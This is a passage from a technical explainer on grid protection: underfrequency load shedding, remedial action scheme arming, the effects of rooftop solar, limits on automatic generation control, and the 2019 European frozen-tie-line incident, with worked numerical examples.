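With a 12% shortage, the first block disconnects 10% of the load and leaves a 2% shortage. Frequency is then at 59.32 Hz and falling by only 0.15 Hz per second, but it drops below 59.3 Hz about an eighth of a second later, and the second block disconnects another 10% of the load. On a 10,000 MW grid, the two blocks disconnect 2,000 MW of load when 1,200 MW would have been enough.

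On a real grid, the second block might well stay connected in this case. At 59.3 Hz, frequency is about 1.2% below normal. If demand fell by 1% for each 1% drop in frequency, the lower demand would cover more than half of the remaining shortage, and governors would need to supply only about 0.8% of the load. But they would have only a fraction of a second to do so. Once the initial shortage exceeds 13.3%, frequency passes 59.3 Hz before the first block disconnects, so the second relay's timer is already running by then.

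Shedding too much load also pushes frequency up. An 8% surplus raises it by 0.6 Hz per second, and if nothing slowed the rise, it would reach 61.8 Hz about four seconds after the second block disconnected. At 61.8 Hz, conventional plants in Texas may trip immediately, which could start a new shortage. Governors would normally reduce the plants' output well before then, but NERC's northeastern standard still requires designers to keep frequency within both a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is 61.8 Hz in the first four seconds and 60.7 Hz after 30 seconds.

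Smaller blocks can reduce the excess. Three blocks of 5% would cover a 12% shortage with an excess of 3%, provided the fourth stayed connected. But smaller blocks usually mean thresholds that are closer together, and frequency keeps falling during each relay's delay. In the 12% case it falls by 0.18 Hz in 0.2 seconds, so frequency would pass the second threshold before the first block disconnected if the thresholds were 0.1 Hz apart. The Texas thresholds are 0.2 Hz apart. If every relay took the full 40 cycles that ERCOT permits, a decline of 0.3 Hz per second would be enough for frequency to reach the next threshold before the previous block disconnected. A longer delay makes false trips less likely, but it also increases the risk of over-shedding.

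Small utilities may have too few feeders to divide their load finely. In the Northeast, a utility with a peak load of at least 100 MW has four fast stages of about 7% each, plus a slow stage of 2–3%. One with a peak load of 25 to 50 MW has a single stage of 28% to 50%.

### What the settings limit, and what the relay cannot measure

A UFLS programme can disconnect only the feeders its relays control, which limits the total load it can shed. The thresholds set the order in which blocks disconnect, and the delays and breakers determine how soon they do. A reviewer can check all of this from a list of relays and settings, without predicting which failure will cause the next shortage.

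Some regions limit the total more tightly than others. In the Northeast, larger utilities have to keep the total between 29.5% and 31.5% of their load, which directly limits over-shedding. The Texas figures are only minimums, but ERCOT forbids a transmission operator from putting its whole obligation into one stage and may require it to move its blocks closer to the minimum amounts. ERCOT also tells utilities to spread the relays geographically so that no single area bears most of the outage.

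The relay does not measure the size of the shortage, so one set to 59.5 Hz opens the same feeder whether the grid is 12% or 40% short. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2014), an earlier version of the continental standard, called for planners to design for shortages of up to 25% of load. A larger shortage can exhaust all the blocks while frequency is still falling. Under ERCOT's rules, ERCOT decides on further steps once frequency drops below 58.5 Hz. But at 1.5 Hz per second, frequency would take only two-thirds of a second to fall from there to 57.5 Hz, where plants may trip immediately, so a person could help only if the decline were much slower.

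The formula can be used to estimate the shortage from the rate of decline, but only if H is known. A fall of 1.5 Hz per second means a 20% shortage if H is 4 seconds and a 15% shortage if H is 3. H depends on which generators are running across the grid, which a relay in a substation cannot measure locally.

A basic relay also opens its breaker at the same threshold regardless of how much power the feeder is carrying. A feeder through a business district may carry a lot on a weekday afternoon and little on a Sunday night. NERC explains that northeastern programmes are based on peak conditions and that the percentages can only be approximate at other times. ERCOT surveys its transmission operators before the annual peak, but an operator that passes the survey must still shed enough load in a real event. That amount is judged against the load the operator was serving when frequency reached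 59.5 Hz.

Customers' equipment adds to the uncertainty. If a large data centre switches to its backup supply when frequency falls, it removes load that the programme's designers expected to stay on, and the relays may shed too much. ERCOT now requires most new large computing sites to stay connected throughout the frequency range in which its load-shedding stages operate, unless they are part of a shedding programme or are paid to reduce demand.

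### When a feeder exports power

Rooftop solar can reverse the effect of opening a feeder. Suppose a feeder's customers use 5 MW on a winter evening and their panels produce nothing. Opening the breaker reduces the shortage by 5 MW. At noon on a mild spring day, the same customers use 3 MW and their panels produce 5 MW, so the feeder exports 2 MW to the rest of the grid. If the relay opens the breaker then, the grid loses those 2 MW and the shortage grows. The customers also lose power, because their panels' inverters shut down once they are cut off from the grid.

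In the 12% case, if the first block had been exporting power equal to 2% of the grid's load, disconnecting it would raise the shortage to 14%, and frequency would fall at 1.05 Hz per second instead of 0.9. Frequency would then reach the next threshold sooner. If the second block was exporting too, disconnecting it would increase the shortage again, even though every relay had acted at the right frequency and after the right delay.

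Solar weakens load shedding long before feeders start to export. Nick Miller, in *UFLS and DER*, points out that each added megawatt of small-scale generation reduces what the relays can achieve. If customers on a network use 1,000 MW and their panels supply 600 MW of it, the network draws only 400 MW from the grid, so opening every feeder would relieve the grid by at most 400 MW. AusNet (2025), a network company in the Australian state of Victoria, interprets the national rules as asking each network to put up to 60% of its customers' total use under UFLS control, where reasonable. It expects this to get harder as solar grows, because its relays act on net flow.

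Rooftop systems may also disconnect themselves during a disturbance, a third problem that AEMO (2020) lists alongside shrinking net load and reverse flows. The feeder then draws more from the grid just when generation is short, even if no relay has opened it.

These problems have been serious in South Australia. The state often imports power through its connection to neighbouring Victoria. ESIG, a group of specialists in grid planning and operation, describes load shedding as the state's main defence if that connection fails during imports. During one decade, South Australia separated from the rest of the grid about once every two years. ESIG adds that the load available for shedding was sometimes known to be too small to stop a cascading failure after a separation.

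AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* records two responses in the state: tighter limits on imports from October 2020, so that a separation would leave a smaller shortage, and automatic disarming of exporting feeders from 2021. Limiting imports works even when there is almost no load left to shed, but it means using less power from neighbouring states at those times.

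Moving the relays closer to customers makes more of the remaining load available to shed. In parts of Victoria, a single relay can control a high-voltage line that supplies several feeders. If one feeder draws 6 MW and another exports 4 MW, opening the line reduces the load on the grid by only 2 MW. Opening just the first feeder would reduce it by 6 MW and leave the solar panels on the second running. *Under Frequency Load Shedding* (2025), a Victorian network's spending proposal, budgets A$22.3 million over five years for relays on individual 22 kV feeders, starting with those that have the most solar and other customer-owned equipment.

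## Arming: deciding when a scheme may act

A RAS acts only if its trigger occurs while the scheme is armed. In the invented example, the scheme should trip four units if lines 1 and 2 are lost while the path carries 2,000 MW. If the path is carrying only 1,200 MW, it should trip nothing, because the remaining lines can carry 1,400 MW. The same breakers open in both cases, so the equipment that detects the outage cannot distinguish between them. The decision to arm the scheme must therefore be based on the path's flow and made before the lines fail.

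### Why schemes spend time disarmed

The lines around Jim Bridger cross high, rugged country and average 0.8 faults a week. Miller and colleagues report that most of these faults require no tripping. The most common kind involves only one of a line's three conductors, and the plant normally runs below the arming level for that kind of fault. A scheme that tripped a 530 MW coal unit after every fault would do so about 40 times a year, usually for no benefit.

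Arming applies to each contingency separately. At a given output, the Jim Bridger scheme may be armed for a severe fault on a line and disarmed for a mild one on the same line. Line flows are a common basis for the decision, but WECC also lists two other factors, the pattern of generation and demand, and the reserves available to support voltage.

Disarming also protects against false triggers. Suppose a scheme is armed only when a transmission path carries more than 1,400 MW, which happens six hours a day. A technician who leaves a switch in the wrong position during the other 18 hours cannot cause it to trip a generator. However, a scheme left disarmed by mistake will not act when it is needed. Because the arming condition is separate from the logic that chooses the action, engineers can also add one to a learned controller whose policy they cannot interpret.

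### In service, available and armed

An operator needs to know three separate things about a scheme, and WECC's guide takes this minimum list from NERC's standard.

| State | What it means | What changes it | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | Staff have put the scheme into use | A switch or command, for example before maintenance | In service or out of service |
| Available | The equipment is able to work | Faults and repairs | Available or not, and ideally which part has failed |
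| Armed | The trigger will now cause action | Grid conditions or the operator's command | Armed or not, often with the generators or loads selected |

An automatically armed scheme can be in service and available all night without being armed. The danger arises when conditions require the scheme but its equipment has failed. The operator may then have to change the flows on the grid quickly so that the grid no longer needs the scheme. On the invented path, that means reducing the flow to 1,400 MW.

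If operators arm a scheme by hand, arming it may be the same step as putting it in service. "Out of service" could then mean either that the flow is low or that a crew is working on the equipment, and the operator needs other information to tell which.

If a scheme has two redundant halves, control room operators should see the status of each. Updates every two to six seconds are fast enough. Many utilities build a dedicated screen for each scheme, where operators can arm or disarm it, change what it will trip and see how any alarm affects it.

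### Who arms the scheme

In the simplest arrangement, an operator follows a written procedure, such as "above 1,400 MW, arm two units." The operator reads the flow and sends a command, or someone at the power plant turns a switch. WECC accepts local switches but says utilities mostly use them at sites staffed around the clock. In *Design and Implementation Of Wide Area Special Protection Schemes*, Madani, Adamiak and Thakur advise designers to consider a second location for manual arming.

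The EMS or the scheme's own processor can combine measurements from several places and recommend arming or disarming, leaving the command to the operator. WECC suggests keeping a lookup table so that the operator can still find the right setting if the calculation is unavailable. A table for human use has room for only a few inputs, so it must use worst-case values for everything else, and an operator following it will sometimes arm more than the software would recommend.

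With automatic arming, the computer also carries out the decision. WECC says the operator should at least see the result. Under AEMO's draft guidelines, operators should generally not have to arm or disarm schemes by hand as conditions change, unless the network's layout changes notably.

Some schemes are always armed. They detect a critical change in the grid as it happens and do not depend on the power flow beforehand. A basic UFLS relay works similarly, since low frequency is evidence of a shortage. These schemes cannot be left disarmed by mistake, but the trigger alone has to separate harmful events from harmless ones.

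Madani and colleagues give a flow chart for an automatic scheme that sheds load when a region is importing power and has already lost a piece of equipment:

1. If imports are below 500 MW, the scheme arms nothing.
2. Above that level, it calculates how much load it would have to shed after the next failure.
3. If enough load is available, it chooses a first group of customers using a 30-minute pointer, which presumably rotates the burden, and adds groups until the total is sufficient.
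4. If there is too little load, it arms everything and sends an alarm to the control room.

The alarm in the fourth step means the scheme can no longer cover the next failure. Only a change elsewhere, such as lower imports, can restore that protection.

Operators can often choose what a scheme will trip even when a computer decides how much. WECC says that if shedding load at either of two substations would work, the scheme should make an initial choice that the operator can override. At Jim Bridger, the controller chooses which units to trip only if the operators have not. An operator might, for example, spare a unit that has just returned from repair.

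### An arming table for the invented path

Each row that arms anything includes one spare 250 MW unit in case a breaker sticks.

| Flow before the loss | Most that must come off the path | Units needed | Units armed | Removed if one breaker sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 MW | Nothing | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Above 1,400, up to 1,650 MW | 250 MW | 1 | 2 | 250 MW |
| Above 1,650, up to 1,900 MW | 500 MW | 2 | 3 | 500 MW |
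| Above 1,900, up to 2,000 MW | 600 MW | 3 | 4 | 750 MW |

Flow is never perfectly steady. If it wavers between 1,645 and 1,655 MW, a controller that follows the table exactly will keep switching between two units and three. Each switch sends new commands to the power plants, and the lines could fail during a switch.

The usual solution is to use different thresholds for rising and falling flow, as a thermostat does with temperature. Suppose the controller arms another unit as soon as flow rises past the edge of a band, but disarms it only when flow falls 50 MW below that edge. The thresholds for disarming are then 1,350, 1,600 and 1,850 MW. Because the margin is below the edge, the scheme never has fewer units armed than the table requires. But if flow has fallen from 1,700 to 1,620 MW when the lines fail, the scheme trips three units although the table requires only two.

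This margin does not protect against a faulty meter. Suppose the flow is rising and the meter reads 100 MW too low:

| True flow | Reading | Units armed | Left on the path if all breakers open | Left on the path if one sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,450 MW | 1,350 MW | 0 | 1,450 MW, too much | No breakers to open |
| 1,700 MW | 1,600 MW | 2 | 1,200 MW | 1,450 MW, too much |
| 1,800 MW | 1,700 MW | 3 | 1,050 MW | 1,300 MW |
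| 1,950 MW | 1,850 MW | 3 | 1,200 MW | 1,450 MW, too much |

At 1,800 MW the error has no effect, because the true flow and the reading are in the same band. At 1,700 and 1,950 MW it uses up the spare unit, so the scheme works only if every breaker opens. At 1,450 MW the error leaves the scheme disarmed, so the generators fall out of step even though all the tripping equipment works. The lowest threshold therefore needs the most accurate measurement.

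Engineers could lower every threshold by 100 MW to allow for the error. The scheme would then start arming at a reading of 1,300 MW. With an accurate meter, losing the lines at 1,350 MW would trip 500 MW of generation unnecessarily. If the meter read 100 MW too high, the same could happen at a true flow just above 1,200 MW.

### Stale and missing data

A frozen measurement can be worse than a missing one because it looks normal. If the flow reading sticks at 1,380 MW early in the morning, the scheme stays disarmed while the real flow climbs to 1,900 MW. An operator looking at the same reading would see no reason to intervene.

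WECC advises designers to check incoming data, for example by comparing the flow at the two ends of a line. It also warns that routine updates to an EMS database can accidentally change or disable arming. At Jim Bridger, the controllers receive EMS data through computers in Casper and Salt Lake City. They rate a source as lower quality when its data is late or unchanging, use the better source, and reject values outside the plausible range.

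### How Jim Bridger calculates its arming levels

The Jim Bridger scheme uses a formula instead of the flow bands. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the controller first identifies which important lines and other equipment are out of service. It selects stored coefficients based on those outages and the season, then combines them with the plant's output, the flows on several paths and the state of the capacitors on the 345 kV lines to calculate up to 64 arming levels.

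For each contingency, the generation to shed is, leaving out a coefficient that is usually 1:

**G = F − A − X**

F is the plant's output or the flow on its lines, A is the arming level, and X is the generation the scheme has already tripped in the last five seconds. If the flow is 2,000 MW and the arming level is 1,800 MW, G is 200 MW, so the controller selects a unit to trip. If G is zero or less, the scheme is in effect disarmed for that contingency.

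The scheme subtracts X, the generation it has already tripped, because the controller freezes its calculations for five seconds after a disturbance, when swinging power flows would make new measurements misleading. Suppose a second line fails during the freeze and the stored calculation calls for tripping 700 MW. If the scheme has just tripped a 530 MW unit, subtracting X leaves 170 MW, so it trips one more unit instead of two.

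Measurement errors near a threshold have also caused trouble in this scheme. It consists of two complete systems, either of which can trip a generator. In tests they "quite often" reached different decisions, mainly because their meters gave slightly different readings. If the two systems tripped different generators, the plant would lose two when losing one was enough. Separate supervisory computers therefore compare the planned actions in advance and, when they differ, allow only the healthier system to act.

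The stored coefficients fill eight tables of 256,000 entries each. Although engineers derived them from studies and wrote the formula themselves, nobody could review so many numbers by reading them. A reviewer therefore has to rely partly on tests. PacifiCorp's engineers can connect one of the two systems to a simulator and run hundreds of scenarios in a few hours.

### Dynamic arming of load-shedding relays

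Opening a UFLS relay's feeder does not help when rooftop solar is making the feeder export power. Dynamic arming, as AEMO calls it, automatically disarms the relay while power flows in reverse.

South Australia made this compulsory for listed sites in the Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator Emergency Standards* (2021). The relays there must measure frequency, and must check the direction of power flow at least once every five minutes. In simplified form, the logic is:

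**open the feeder = (frequency low for the full delay) AND (feeder drawing power when last measured)**

The sky can clear within five minutes, so a feeder that was drawing 0.5 MW at noon might be exporting 0.5 MW at 12:04 with its relay still armed. The error is usually small, because a feeder that changes direction so quickly was probably drawing little power. But if clouds cleared over a whole city, the same error could occur at many relays at once.

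SA Power Networks, the company that runs the state's local network, reports in its plan *Complying with the Voltage Management & Under Frequency Load Shedding Emergency Standards* (2023) that more than half of its load-shedding blocks exported power at some point in 2020. At the worst moment, the blocks together were exporting 60 MW. AEMO's forecasts for the lowest point in 2022 ranged from 120 to 360 MW of net exports.

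SA Power Networks expected the new equipment to restore up to 400 MW of load shedding. Most of its old relays could not measure the direction of flow, and many controlled a whole substation or an incoming line instead of a single feeder. The standard required it to install more than 350 new relays and reconfigure another 200. The company estimated that dynamic arming would cost A$23.4 million and planned to do the work between 2022/23 and 2024/25, starting with relays that needed only reprogramming. These targets date from January 2023 and do not show that every relay is now in service.

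In 2023, AEMO studied whether to block exporting circuits in Victoria on 66 kV lines, on 22 kV feeders or at individual customers' smart meters. In the Victorian spending proposal for relays on 22 kV feeders, *Under Frequency Load Shedding*, work would continue into the 2031–36 regulatory period.

### What an operator can judge

An operator has no time to intervene between a RAS trigger and its action, so human judgement has to come earlier. Suppose flow on the invented path rises from 1,300 to 1,950 MW over two hours each morning. It climbs by about 5.4 MW a minute, so a warning 50 MW before the edge of a band gives the operator about nine minutes, which is enough time to check the table and send a command. But if a neighbouring line fails and 300 MW suddenly shifts onto the path, the scheme may need two more units armed immediately, and the path is exposed to the next failure until the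 operator responds.

Manual arming is also repetitive. The morning rise crosses three thresholds and the evening fall crosses them again, so operators send about 2,200 commands a year. If lines 1 and 2 fail together once in five years, operators will send nearly 11,000 commands between failures, and most mistakes will have no visible consequence. An operator could save effort by leaving four units armed all day, but the scheme might then trip 1,000 MW when no tripping was needed.

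An operator's approval of a computed recommendation adds little if the operator and the computer rely on the same reading. The operator can confirm that 1,660 is more than 1,650, but the computer has already done that, and a frozen meter would give them both the same wrong reading. More complicated limits are harder to check by eye. Miller and colleagues say PacifiCorp's operators often had trouble tracking the changing capacity of the Jim Bridger corridor, and the new controllers calculate that limit for them.

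An operator's approval is a real check when the operator has information the computer lacks, such as a crew's plan to take line 3 out of service, and has an alternative, such as reducing the flow. This supports AEMO's approach of automating routine arming and involving people when the network changes. WECC leaves the choice to each owner. Both positions are based more on engineering judgement than on measured rates of operator error, so the case for automatic arming is plausible but not proven.

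The Wyoming disturbance shows the risk of relying too much on human review. PacifiCorp's staff had time to think before they deactivated the Aeolus scheme, but their flawed study gave them no reason to keep it armed.

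## Automatic generation control: limits on range and ramp rate

A RAS acts only when one of its listed events occurs, whereas AGC adjusts some power plants in response to almost any change in its measurements. Engineers therefore limit how far and how fast AGC can change the plants' output, since they can't limit it by restricting what triggers it.

### The loop, step by step

AGC balances one area of the grid, which tie-lines connect to its neighbours. Each cycle runs as follows:

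1. The EMS collects the flow on every tie-line, the grid's frequency and the output of each plant. NERC notes that most systems poll these points one after another, so the readings are slightly out of step with each other.
2. The software computes ACE, the area's imbalance in megawatts.
3. A filter smooths ACE.
4. A controller turns the smoothed ACE into a total change in output.
5. The software divides this total among the plants on AGC, for example in fixed shares. It sends each plant either a new set-point in megawatts or short "raise" and "lower" pulses.
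6. Each plant's own controls change its output over the following seconds or minutes, and the result appears in the measurements of later cycles.

NERC's formula for the second step is:

**ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B × (FA − FS) − IME**

- NIA is the actual net interchange, the sum of the flows on all the tie-lines. Flow out of the area is positive.
- NIS is the scheduled net interchange, which is what the area has agreed to sell minus what it has agreed to buy.
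- B is the frequency bias, the area's share of the duty to correct frequency. It is a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, and the 10 converts it to MW per Hz.
- FA and FS are the actual and scheduled frequency.
- IME corrects for known errors in the tie-line meters and should be close to zero.

Areas in the western grid add a term to their area control error (ACE) to correct the accumulated error of clocks that keep time by the grid's frequency. A positive ACE means the area is generating too much.

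The bias term stops AGC from reversing the governors' response. Suppose a plant fails in another area, frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, and governors in this area respond with an extra 25 MW, which flows out over the tie-lines. Interchange is now 25 MW above schedule, and a controller that used only interchange would cut generation by 25 MW. If the frequency bias B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, the bias term is −10 × (−50) × (−0.05), or −25 MW. ACE is then zero, so AGC leaves the extra generation in place.

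The filter smooths out second-to-second changes in demand, which are too fast for a steam plant to follow. It also reduces the effect of a single bad reading. With a four-second cycle, one false value of 600 MW raises a one-minute average by only 40 MW. But a real change takes a full minute to show completely in that average.

A common type of controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the present ACE, to an integral term, which sums ACE over time. The integral term makes the correction grow if even a small error persists. Without it, the loop would settle with some error remaining, because the plants would return to their scheduled output as soon as ACE reached zero.

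### Limits on what the loop can command

In this invented example, an area has five plants on AGC, which can move each plant up to 60 MW above or below its scheduled output, at up to 12 MW a minute. Together the plants have a regulating range of 300 MW in each direction and a maximum ramp rate of 60 MW a minute.

A plant's regulating range is usually only part of its capacity. A 500 MW unit scheduled at 400 MW might accept AGC commands between 340 and 460 MW and ignore commands outside that range. When AGC has used up most of its range, operators restore it by changing the output of other generators, or by buying or selling power.

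A steam plant's ramp rate has a physical limit because rapid temperature changes strain thick metal parts. A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly, so it ramps slowly only if someone has programmed it to.

Engineers can also cap the change in set-point that each control cycle may command. With a ramp limit of 60 MW a minute, the cap for a four-second cycle is 4 MW. This stops one corrupt calculation from sending a plant a distant set-point, which the plant would then move toward at its own full speed. A ramp limit measured against the clock is still needed, because software that stalls and then runs ten cycles in quick succession can command ten steps.

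AGC does nothing while ACE is within a deadband, perhaps 10 MW either side of zero. This spares the plants many small reversals and has little downside, since NERC's rules don't require ACE to be zero. NERC's main measure of control performance multiplies ACE by the frequency error, so an area that generates slightly too much while the grid's frequency is low scores better than one in perfect balance.

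The integral term needs a limit of its own. Suppose the area is 400 MW short, AGC has raised its plants by the full 300 MW, and ACE stays at −100 MW for half an hour. If the integral term adds 10 MW to the request each minute, the request ends up 300 MW above what the plants can deliver. When demand falls and ACE becomes +100 MW, the integral term subtracts 10 MW a minute, so (ignoring the proportional term) the plants stay at their upper limit for another half hour while the area generates too much. Control engineers call this windup. The usual anti-windup measure is to stop adding to the integral while the output is at its limit and ACE would push it further.

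Finally, a plant operator can take a unit off AGC and run it locally, for instance because a boiler pump is failing. AGC then loses that unit's 60 MW of range and has to divide its corrections among the other four. The unit's status must be updated in the software, or AGC will keep assigning a fifth of every correction to a unit that doesn't respond.

### The most a wrong command can do

These limits give a bound on the harm from any wrong command. Let R be the furthest that AGC can move the plants from their present output in the wrong direction, and r their combined ramp rate. In t minutes, the plants can't move by more than r × t, and they can never move by more than R. Therefore:

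**output error after t minutes ≤ the smaller of R and r × t**

Suppose the invented area is importing 400 MW, as scheduled, over a single tie-line, and the reading from that line drops to zero. The measured interchange is now 0 and the schedule is −400, so ACE jumps to +400 MW. The area appears to be generating 400 MW too much, and AGC lowers the plants' output as fast as it can.

The real import rises as the plants reduce their output, but the lost reading stays at zero. Frequency falls slightly, which barely changes ACE. With a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, a fall of 0.014 Hz lowers ACE by only 7 MW, to +393 MW. The loop therefore keeps lowering output until the plants reach the bottom of their range.

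Dividing the missing megawatts by the grid's frequency response gives the change in frequency. The frequency response is the number of megawatts that governors and motors together contribute for each 0.1 Hz. NERC gives an observed response of 2,103 MW per 0.1 Hz for the eastern grid, based on its 2018 reliability report, but the minimum that eastern areas together had to provide for 2025 was 922.9 MW per 0.1 Hz, according to NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025).

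| Time since the reading was lost | Largest output error | Fall in frequency at the observed response | Fall at the 2025 required minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 MW | 0.003 Hz | 0.007 Hz |
| 2 minutes | 120 MW | 0.006 Hz | 0.013 Hz |
| 5 minutes | 300 MW | 0.014 Hz | 0.033 Hz |
| 1 hour | 300 MW | 0.014 Hz | 0.033 Hz |

The observed figure is several years old, but NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025) lists frequency response among the measures that are improving or stable. Even at the required minimum response, frequency falls by a small fraction of the 0.5 Hz or more needed to start load shedding.

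The same error would change frequency more on a smaller grid. By NERC's figures for frequency response, a 300 MW error would move frequency by about 0.02 Hz on the western grid and about 0.045 Hz in Texas. The error in Texas would need a different cause, because Texas is a single area whose AGC follows frequency alone. For comparison, Texas RE, which oversees reliability in Texas under NERC, lists a requirement that the grid survive the loss of 2,750 MW without frequency falling below 59.3 Hz.

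R has to be measured from the plants' actual output. If AGC had already raised them by the full 300 MW when the reading failed, it could lower them by 600 MW over ten minutes. The bound also leaves out any change in demand that AGC fails to correct. If demand rises by 100 MW while AGC lowers the plants by 300 MW, the area ends up 400 MW short.

### Missing and wrong data

AGC software can reject a reading that is implausible, such as 900 MW on a line that can carry 500, or a jump of 400 MW in one cycle when no breaker has opened. It must then use another value, which may come from the meter at the far end of the line or from the state estimator, a program that calculates the most likely flow on every line from all the grid's measurements.

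AGC can run on the frequency term alone if every tie-line reading is lost but frequency is still good, or on interchange alone if frequency is missing. NERC's *Frequency Response and Bias*, an earlier standard, calls these "flat-frequency" and "flat-tie" control and names them as the two basic alternatives to normal control. The drawback of flat-frequency control is that the area tries to correct its neighbours' imbalances, while flat-tie control reverses the support its governors have just given them.

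Otherwise, the software can hold the last set-points for a while, or suspend AGC and alert the operator, who then has to direct the plants by hand. An early NERC standard, *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), required manual control whenever AGC wasn't working. The later *Balancing Authority Control* leaves more to the company running the area. It requires the system that computes ACE to be available for 99.5% of the year, which permits almost 44 hours of outage, and requires that the operator be able to see flags for missing or invalid data. If the area can't compute ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes, it has to notify the regional reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the problem starting.

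Holding the set-points is safe when the area's balance is changing slowly and the gap is short, and the governors still respond to frequency in the meantime. At night, when demand might drift by 1 MW a minute, holding for ten minutes puts the area about 10 MW out of balance. During a morning rise of 20 MW a minute, the same hold leaves it 200 MW short. Holding is also unsafe just after a large plant has tripped, because AGC is then supposed to replace the lost output. The same is true at the hour, when the agreed exchanges with neighbours often change by hundreds of megawatts. If the fault went unnoticed for three minutes before the hold began, the held set-points include three minutes of wrong commands, or up to 180 MW in the invented area, so the software would do better to return to set-points from before the fault.

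Holding the last measurement is more dangerous than holding the last set-point. A held set-point stops the plants, whereas a held measurement leaves the controller running and correcting an imbalance that may no longer exist. (A RAS has a different problem when it loses an input, since it may have only one chance to act.)

### Four frozen readings in January 2019

On 9 January 2019 at 13:25, a telecommunication line failed between substations at St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. The line carried readings from four 220 kV tie-lines to TenneT, one of the German grid operators. The fullest account is *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators.

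The equipment sent a new value only when the flow changed, so when the line failed, the readings stayed at their last values. German wind farms were producing 34 GW at the time, and the four lines were exporting 723 MW to Austria. Over that night and the next day, wind output dropped to 4 GW and the real flow reversed, until Germany was importing up to 330 MW. TenneT's controller was still using the old figure of 723 MW of exports, so it calculated a false surplus of up to about 1,000 MW and lowered generation to remove it.

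Frequency across continental Europe ran below 50 Hz for almost two days, by 0.03 Hz on average and 0.06 Hz at most. ENTSO-E used a figure of about 27,000 MW per Hz for the grid's response, so an error of 1,000 MW accounts for only 0.037 Hz. Either the grid was responding more weakly than usual or other imbalances added to the deviation. ENTSO-E names one such imbalance, a small persistent shortage in Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro.

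TenneT's controller compared two values for each line, but both were copies of the same reading, so the comparison could not reveal an error in that reading. When staff checked the inputs at 17:00 on 10 January, the two values agreed and ACE looked normal. At 23:00 they telephoned the neighbouring operators to compare flows. These also matched, because TenneT read out figures from other meters, which were working correctly. The next morning, staff compared the controller's own inputs with the calculated flows on the lines, found the difference and corrected it at 09:37.

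At 21:02 on 10 January, the lingering deviation coincided with a frequency swing that recurs in Europe when hourly market schedules change, and frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the lowest since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut about 1,700 MW of industrial demand under contract, and frequency recovered within minutes.

ENTSO-E (2019) announced that the security of supply had never been endangered, but according to its technical report, almost all the fast reserves were in use and another large disturbance could have meant disconnecting more customers. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected to the emphasis on market schedules and called the frozen readings the actual cause. On ENTSO-E's figures, the lingering deviation accounted for about 0.06 Hz of the 0.192 Hz drop, which leaves roughly 0.13 Hz for the change of schedules. Eurelectric is right that the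 frozen readings turned a routine swing into an unusual one, but the change of schedules still accounted for most of the drop.

The ramp limit gave no protection here because the false surplus grew over many hours, far more slowly than power plants can change their output. The other areas' AGC did not correct the deviation either. Their governors had raised output, but their bias terms cancelled the extra exports, so their own ACE was close to zero, as the formula is designed to ensure.

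Austria's controller took its readings from a different source and worked normally. NERC requires both neighbours to use a common source for each tie-line. If Austria had used the same frozen readings, its AGC would have raised output by about as much as Germany's lowered it. The flow between the two countries would have been wrong, but frequency would have stayed near 50 Hz, so there would have been no low frequency to prompt an investigation.

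ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes the checks that followed. Grid operators are to send the two measurements for each line over separate paths, and to raise an alarm if a reading doesn't change for a set period, such as one minute. They can also compare each reading with the state estimator's value and exclude it from AGC if the two disagree. Another alarm, which works even if the faulty reading hasn't been identified, sounds when a clock driven by the grid drifts by six seconds within four hours. A steady deviation of 0.03 Hz would trigger it in under three hours. In 2019, more than twenty hours passed before anyone noticed the problem.

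Such deviations still occur despite these checks. According to a document from NESO, the operator of Great Britain's grid, continental Europe missed its frequency target in 2023 because of long-lasting deviations. These can have causes other than bad readings.

### What the bound leaves out

Size and rate limits apply to the command after the controller has produced it, so they hold even if the controller receives bad meter readings, contains a programming error, outputs random numbers, or learned its behaviour from data. A reviewer has to establish what the limits are, that the plants or a separate program enforce them, and that no command can bypass them. Enforcing them at the plant is safest because a fault in the central software can't remove them there.

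The range limit applies only to AGC, so operators who act on AGC's figures can unintentionally defeat it and multiply an error. If AGC has lowered its plants by 300 MW because of a false reading, an operator who trusts the same ACE may shut down another generator to give AGC its range back. AGC can then lower its plants by another 300 MW.

The bound also applies to only one area at a time, so ten areas that share a software fault could together be off by 3,000 MW. It takes no account of location either. An extra 300 MW hardly affects frequency, but it could overload a nearby line that was already close to its limit.

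The limits also don't prevent oscillation. Suppose the plants take two minutes to respond and the controller is too aggressive. It keeps raising the plants' output targets because the effect of earlier increases hasn't yet appeared in ACE, so it overshoots, then does the same in the other direction. If the direction reverses every five minutes, output in the hypothetical area can swing back and forth by 300 MW without breaking either limit, and the neighbouring areas have to absorb each swing.

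The ramp limit restrains fast oscillation. If the direction reverses every two seconds, output can move only 2 MW each way. This matters because large grids have natural swings lasting a few seconds, which a much bigger push could amplify. Slow oscillation calls for better tuning. *An automatic generation control with adaptive frequency bias setting* examines one method, adjusting the bias to operating conditions to reduce excessive regulation and oscillating tie-line flows.

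Engineers could also cap the total movement in an hour. Swings of 300 MW every five minutes add up to 3,600 MW of movement an hour, so a cap of 1,000 MW would stop them after about 17 minutes. On a gusty day, though, a controller that is working correctly might reach the same cap while balancing changes in wind power, and AGC would stop when the area needed it.

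## What a scheme does when part of it fails

A railway signal is fail-safe if it turns red when it loses power, because trains are delayed but nobody gets hurt. A grid scheme has no equivalent failure state that is safe in all conditions. On the invented path, the RAS should trip four 250 MW units if lines 1 and 2 fail at a flow of 2,000 MW. If the scheme fails silent, nothing happens until those lines fail, and then the generators fall out of step. If it fails active, it trips the units whenever it loses power, so a dead battery can take up to 1,000 MW off the grid. A bigger scheme that failed this way could cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. At night, when the path carries only 1,200 MW, the grid doesn't need the trip, so failing silent is harmless.

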